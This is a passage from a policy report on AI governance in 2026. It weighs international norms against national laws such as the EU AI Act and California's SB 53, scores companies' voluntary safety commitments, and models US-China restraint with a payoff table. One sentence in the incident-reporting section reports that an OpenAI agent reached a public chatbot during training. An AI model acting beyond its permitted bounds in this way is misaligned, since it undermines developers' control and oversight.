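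This is the clearest case of governments taking up an idea that scientists had also urged, but the scientists probably did not cause it. The summer's accidents had given both governments a strong reason of their own, and a treasury secretary did the negotiating.

### Advice, meetings and enforcement

The bodies often grouped together as "international AI governance" differ most in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

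| Role | Examples | What a developer risks by ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | The UN scientific panel; the report that Bengio chairs; the British and American testing institutes | Bad publicity, and perhaps its own government's attention |
| Convening | The International Dialogues on AI Safety; Pugwash; the summits; the UN's Global Dialogue; the US–China dialogue | Very little |
| Enforcing within one jurisdiction | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department; Chinese regulators | Fines, loss of a market or loss of access to chips |
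| Enforcing internationally | The UN Security Council, in principle | Measures that its government would have to carry out |

No meeting on AI has created a body that can enforce anything. The bodies with powers over developers got them from national or European legislation, and the Security Council dates from 1945. The institutes are unusual because they only advise but have technical skill. A government could turn one into an inspectorate by making its tests compulsory, and the institute would already have staff who understand the models.

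The body that the researchers asked for in October would need to enforce rules as well as advise, since they rejected voluntary commitments as insufficient. It could publish standards immediately, but it could enter a company's data centre or demand an incident report only if the country where the company operates had given it that right. That country is the United States for the leading closed developers and China for the developers of most of the largest open-weight models.

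The Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the Finnish and Norwegian call appeared. The Council can in theory override reluctant governments, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

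## Should international norms come before legislation?

The European Union and California already have laws on frontier models in force, although scientists had not first agreed on a worldwide norm to build on. Norms are more useful between rival governments, because no legislature can bind both the United States and China. A body like Pugwash could help the two countries prepare an agreement. That possibility is not a reason to delay domestic laws, since companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises.

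### The case for norms first

Supporters of norms mostly argue that norms are faster to establish than laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people had used a large language model, and the draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In contrast, seven American companies agreed to safety commitments with the White House in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

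Norms are also easier to revise. A developer can rewrite its safety policy in weeks, whereas governments usually have to negotiate and ratify an amendment to a treaty. Legislators can get some of this flexibility by passing a short law and letting a regulator fill in the details. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law.

A government can also accept a norm when it could never ratify a treaty. An American president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected one banning all nuclear tests. The United States still held no nuclear test explosions for at least another 25 years. But it had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could learn much of what it needed from computer simulations, so it gave up fairly little by keeping this norm, far less than an AI company gives up by holding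 back its best model.

### How soft law becomes hard law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat the difference between hard and soft law as a matter of degree. A rule is softer when it is less legally binding, less precise, or gives a court or other third party less power to interpret and apply it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, finalised in 2024, is one of many recent texts in a field that a Lawfare article calls already fragmented. It is a binding treaty, but each country can decide how to apply it to private companies, so it is softer than its legal status suggests.

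According to Abbott and Snidal, governments tend to choose soft rules when they are unsure how a problem will develop or are reluctant to give up control. They choose hard rules when a government that cheats could gain a lot at the others' expense, because binding rules make promises easier to believe. Frontier AI gives them reasons to choose both, since nobody knows what next year's models will be able to do and developers are strongly tempted to race. Governments could keep the technical standards flexible but make the duties to report and to admit inspectors binding.

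*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how norms spread. A few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments. If enough governments adopt the norm, others follow quickly, largely to protect their reputations. Eventually people take the norm for granted, and it becomes part of law, professional training and routine. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the rapid spread rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It also requires support from the states that the norm can't work without.

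The proposal's example is the campaign against landmines. About 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its neighbours Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty. The norm was weakest among governments that felt threatened by a rival, and the United States and China feel threatened by each other over AI.

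A third of the UN's members is about 64 countries. More countries than that backed the New Delhi declaration on AI, but it called for so little from governments that there was hardly any norm to spread. The Finnish and Norwegian call was more demanding, but only 20 countries backed it, not including the United States or China.

The rules on trade in dangerous chemicals show how a voluntary international norm can become binding. In 1989 two UN agencies started a voluntary scheme in which governments declared which hazardous chemicals they would accept, and exporting countries were expected to respect those decisions. Officials ran the scheme for nine years and learned which chemicals to list and how to exchange the information. Governments then made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which came into force in 2004. By then they already knew how to operate the treaty, but the process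 had taken fifteen years, and AI developers would release dozens of generations of models in that time.

Law can also come first and create the norm. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, other countries followed, and the UN adopted a treaty on women's political rights only in 1952. Finnemore and Sikkink use women's suffrage as an example of a norm that campaigners carried from domestic into international politics.

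### The case against waiting

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) urged governments not to rely on voluntary commitments. They wrote shortly before the Bletchley summit, when companies were starting to adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company tests its models as they grow and promises to add safeguards if the tests reveal dangerous abilities.

Miotti and Wasil object that this reverses the usual burden of proof. The builder of a nuclear power station has to show that it will be safe, but an AI company can carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. Nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or a reliable test for each one. The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, and nobody can punish it for changing its mind.

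They were especially worried about an escape clause in the policies, which allowed a company to break its own rules if, in its own judgment, a competitor was about to create an unacceptable risk. A single breach could then release all the other companies from their promises.

Later events partly support Miotti and Wasil's prediction that competition would weaken companies' safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, partly because its rivals had made no such promise.

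Voluntary promises may also delay statutes, because a government can point to them as proof that it has acted. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments intended them to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to replace them. But Congress has gone much longer without passing a general privacy law, so it might not have acted on AI even without the commitments.

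Miotti and Wasil's alternative illustrates the opposite danger, of fixing a law too early. They wanted to ban anyone outside a single international project from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Both A.X K2 and Kimi K2.5 exceed that limit, although the final run for A.X K2 would have cost only about $3 million. Miotti and Wasil might welcome a ban that covers such models, since they want to stop the race to build larger systems. But governments would find it very hard to police runs that so many companies can afford.

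### The edited babies

Biologists tested a norm of this kind after 2015. In December 2015, the American and Chinese academies of sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference forty years earlier, chaired the organising committee. In its closing statement, the committee said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited eggs, sperm or embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

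In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter human cells. The father had HIV, but doctors already had much safer ways to prevent him from passing it to a child. Several American scientists had known something of the plan. Some had advised He against it, but none had warned the public.

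He Jiankui broke a national rule as well as an international norm, so the lack of a law does not fully explain what happened. In 2003, China's health ministry prohibited fertility clinics from editing embryos for reproduction, but its rules carried weak penalties and nobody enforced them well. Investigators also found that he had used a forged ethics approval.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The charge was illegal medical practice, because Chinese criminal law did not yet mention gene editing. Legislators then passed a civil code, in force since January 2021, that requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. They also amended the criminal law, with effect from March 2021, to make implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, punishable by up to seven years in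 prison in the worst cases.

The norm failed to stop He Jiankui, but it gave scientists around the world, including many in China, a shared standard by which they condemned him within days. This probably made it easier for Chinese legislators to write the law. They acted after the damage, which was terrible for the children but limited to a few people. If a developer broke a norm by releasing the weights of a dangerous model, a law passed afterward could not withdraw the copies.

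### Did AI companies keep their promises?

The White House commitments of 2023 are the best-studied test for AI. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft
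- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated content
- to publish what their models can do and where they fail
- to study risks to society
- to use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. They searched each of the 16 companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

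The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%. But Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclosed, so a company with excellent security that kept the details secret would have received no points.

The study also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and include the largest developers, which might have tested their models and published reports without the promises. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring. They recommend precise promises suited to each company's business, with public evidence that the company has kept them.

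At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, saying which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. It would not develop or release any model that it could not keep below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, including Zhipu and two other Chinese developers.

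Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored twelve of the resulting frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would accept or specify which abilities would make it pause development.

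These percentages do not mean that companies broke most of their promises. Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against a high outside standard, whereas Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own words. A company could have kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework and still scored 20%. But the missing limits matter, because a promise to stop at an intolerable risk means little until the company says which risks it considers intolerable.

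Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the first version experimental, said it was keeping them. The commitments did not settle whether an "experimental" model that millions of people can use counts as released, and they named no one to decide.

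The White House accord of September 2026 deals with some of these faults. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) adds that company boards must oversee the measures and that the accord leaves room for federal legislation later. Audits are an improvement on 2023, at least if the auditors can publish bad results.

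In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they cannot inspect one another's data centres. Only six companies signed the accord, so it has no effect on Chinese developers, Amazon or Mistral. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

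### The laws already in force

Three laws now set duties for frontier developers in Europe and the two American states that have gone furthest.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | General-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies as in California |
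| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

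Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, report that the EU amended its AI law to postpone the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendment left the rules for general-purpose models intact. The EU postponed the duties because the standards and tools that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

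This delay is the best recent evidence for the norms-first view. European legislators had passed a binding law that relied on technical standards experts had not finished writing. But those experts were writing standards only for Europe and had a legal deadline, and a worldwide conference without a deadline would hardly have finished sooner.

For general-purpose models, experts did write the details more or less in time, because the law required them. The AI Act called for a code of practice that developers could follow to show they were complying. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. They finished in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code is voluntary, but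 a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

This reverses the order Chehadé wants. Governments passed the law, scientists then helped to write the technical rules, and companies had a legal reason to adopt them. But norms and laws on AI have influenced each other. The developers' earlier promises were useful because both the European code and SB 53 require the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul.

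*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, explains why a government might legislate before it knows exactly what to require. Acting too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may allow serious harm to happen first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check it. Legislators can use what they learn to write a stricter law later, so a law can serve the exploratory purpose that supporters of norms usually assign to soft law.

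SB 53 is modest in other ways. It doesn't require developers to get permission to train or release a model, and its threshold leaves out developers of models like Kimi K2.5. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs better ways to test models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The European duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the duty depends on how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition requires harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. OpenAI's agent apparently harmed nobody when it reached a public chatbot in September 2026, so the incident would probably not count even if the Act fully covered accidents during training. Regulators could learn a lot from near misses, and a norm could help by leading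 developers to report more than the law requires.

The US government still has no comparable statute, but it has intervened directly. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. An article in War on the Rocks argues that, without a proper institution to check companies' safety claims, such cases end up being decided on unverified claims. Acting case by case lets a government move quickly, but developers cannot tell in advance what it will require.

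Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in June, while a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated a draft Great American AI Act. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress rather than the states must act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. They have a point, since California cannot negotiate with China. But if the states had waited for Congress, American developers would still have no statutory duty to publish a safety framework.

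### Can a national law spread on its own?

A national law can change conduct abroad if companies find it easier to follow one strict rule everywhere than a different rule in each country. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*, because foreign companies often adopt standards set by the EU. The effect requires a market too valuable to leave, a regulator able to enforce the rule, and a product that the company can't cheaply split into a strict version and a lax one.

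An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, describes a case where xAI easily varied its chatbot's behaviour by country. People had used the chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised fake images of real people. Several governments objected within days, and xAI blocked these images only where they were illegal. Filtering answers by country costs a developer little, so a law about a model's answers may have hardly any effect abroad.

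Companies can vary what a model says by region much more easily than they can vary how it is trained. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model won't train a second one for Europe, and if European law makes it test whether the model can help with biological weapons, people everywhere benefit. Laws about how developers train, test and secure their models should therefore have more effect abroad than laws about what the models may say. This is encouraging, because the most serious risks depend largely on training and security.

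A developer can also leave the market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products others built with the model. Developers of open-weight models can be especially hard to regulate, because many earn little in Europe.

Legislators can copy a foreign law as well. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also sets safety duties for models above 10^26 FLOP. These governments did not need a worldwide norm first. China writes its own rules, however, and only an agreement with China, not Californian or European law, could give Beijing a reason to stop a Chinese developer from releasing dangerous weights.

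### Certifying countries

Several plans for binding international rules go further than any scientists' conference could. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from the leaders of AI companies make the legal work on such rules urgent. The plans differ mainly in how they would persuade governments to join.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments set up an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's regulator enforced minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The paper bases the idea on bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts to prevent money laundering.

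Aviation shows how such pressure works. In May 2021 the US government decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. This gave the Mexican government a strong reason to improve its regulator, and the US government did not have to inspect each airline or punish any for breaking a rule.

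Each member might be tempted to keep trading while the others enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that ignored the ban would lose access to the other members' markets. They would also leave inspections of companies to national regulators, so that foreign inspectors are less likely to learn a developer's secrets.

The scheme needs national laws, capable regulators, and markets large enough that exclusion from them would hurt. It also needs the United States to join. If the US government refused, European members would have to ban AI services that many of their own companies depend on, and they would probably back down. A ban on a model would also be harder to enforce than a ban on a machine, because people can download a model without it passing through customs.

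A Pugwash-style body cannot restrict access to a market, but it could help write the minimum standards that Trager and colleagues say the world must broadly agree on before the scheme can work. Scientists from countries with different interests could run the same test on the same model and check whether they get the same result. Regulators would also have to take part, because a standard is useless if no regulator can apply it.

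### Four institutions and the supply of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would use access to chips as the main incentive. He proposes four institutions, which governments could build gradually:

- national regulators that assess large training runs in advance, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a developer may release a risky model
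- an International AI Agency that develops common safeguards and checks whether countries apply them
- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without a certified regulator cannot import advanced chips
- a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models.

Belfield wants national legislation to begin before a worldwide agreement, and would build the international agency from the existing network of testing institutes. The laws of 2026 are still well short of his first institution, because European and Californian developers have to report and assess risks but don't need approval before a training run.

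The plan is based on the idea that only five to ten companies need close supervision, because frontier training will cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Belfield acknowledges that his plans would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training across many sites changed this. Both have advanced since he wrote. Frontier training is still extremely expensive, but a developer can now train a model a few months behind the leaders for far less.

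Scientists can't supply chips, enter data centres or pay for a project on this scale. Governments would also have to gain China's support. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project, after the United States and its allies have combined their resources. The Chinese government might well see the project as an attempt to make an American lead permanent, much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. Unofficial talks would be most useful before the project began, while its designers could still change it in response to Chinese objections.

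### When is restraint rational?

Martin and Kelly's two-part proposal in Just Security deals with the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is rational for each state, and *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) presents a model of governance. If Martin and Kelly are right about restraint, the two governments don't need to trust or like each other to reach an agreement.

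To illustrate what the argument depends on, suppose the US and Chinese governments can each restrain their developers or let them race. Each outcome has two values out of five, the first for the United States and the second for China.

| | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Washington races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Beijing shows restraint, Washington does better by showing restraint too (4 rather than 3). If Beijing races, Washington does better by racing (2 rather than 0). Let *q* be the chance that Beijing shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*q* to Washington and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. Both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it seriously doubts that the other will show restraint.

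Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects a lasting military advantage. Washington then does better by racing, whatever Beijing does, and the same is true for Beijing. Both race and get 2 each, though they could have had 4 each by both holding back. A written norm would not change this. Restraint would be worthwhile only if racing brought a penalty or put future cooperation at risk.

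Much therefore depends on whether leaders think the winner of a race would be safe. If they came to believe the winner might lose control of its own system, the value of racing alone would fall, perhaps from 5 to 3. Pugwash scientists tried to change Soviet beliefs about missile defence in a similar way. AI scientists from both countries could examine the evidence on loss of control together and report to their own governments. They can't penalise cheating or guarantee the findings they hope for.

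They could also raise *q* by finding ways for each side to check on the other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) have begun this work in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper, and the Safe AI Forum, which supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published it in November. The paper draws on past cooperation between countries to examine what verification could achieve for AI and its limits. The idea of sealed seismometers came from the same kind of collaboration in 1962, and governments took it up because they were already negotiating.

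In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that anyone can build international institutions so far in advance. The summits produced none, disagreements among members have paralysed the G7, and the US government came close to closing its own testing institute. His criticism applies better to new organisations, which need governments' money and consent from the start, than to unofficial talks, which need little of either. Participants in such talks have also had somewhere to send their results since September 2026, when the US and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI.
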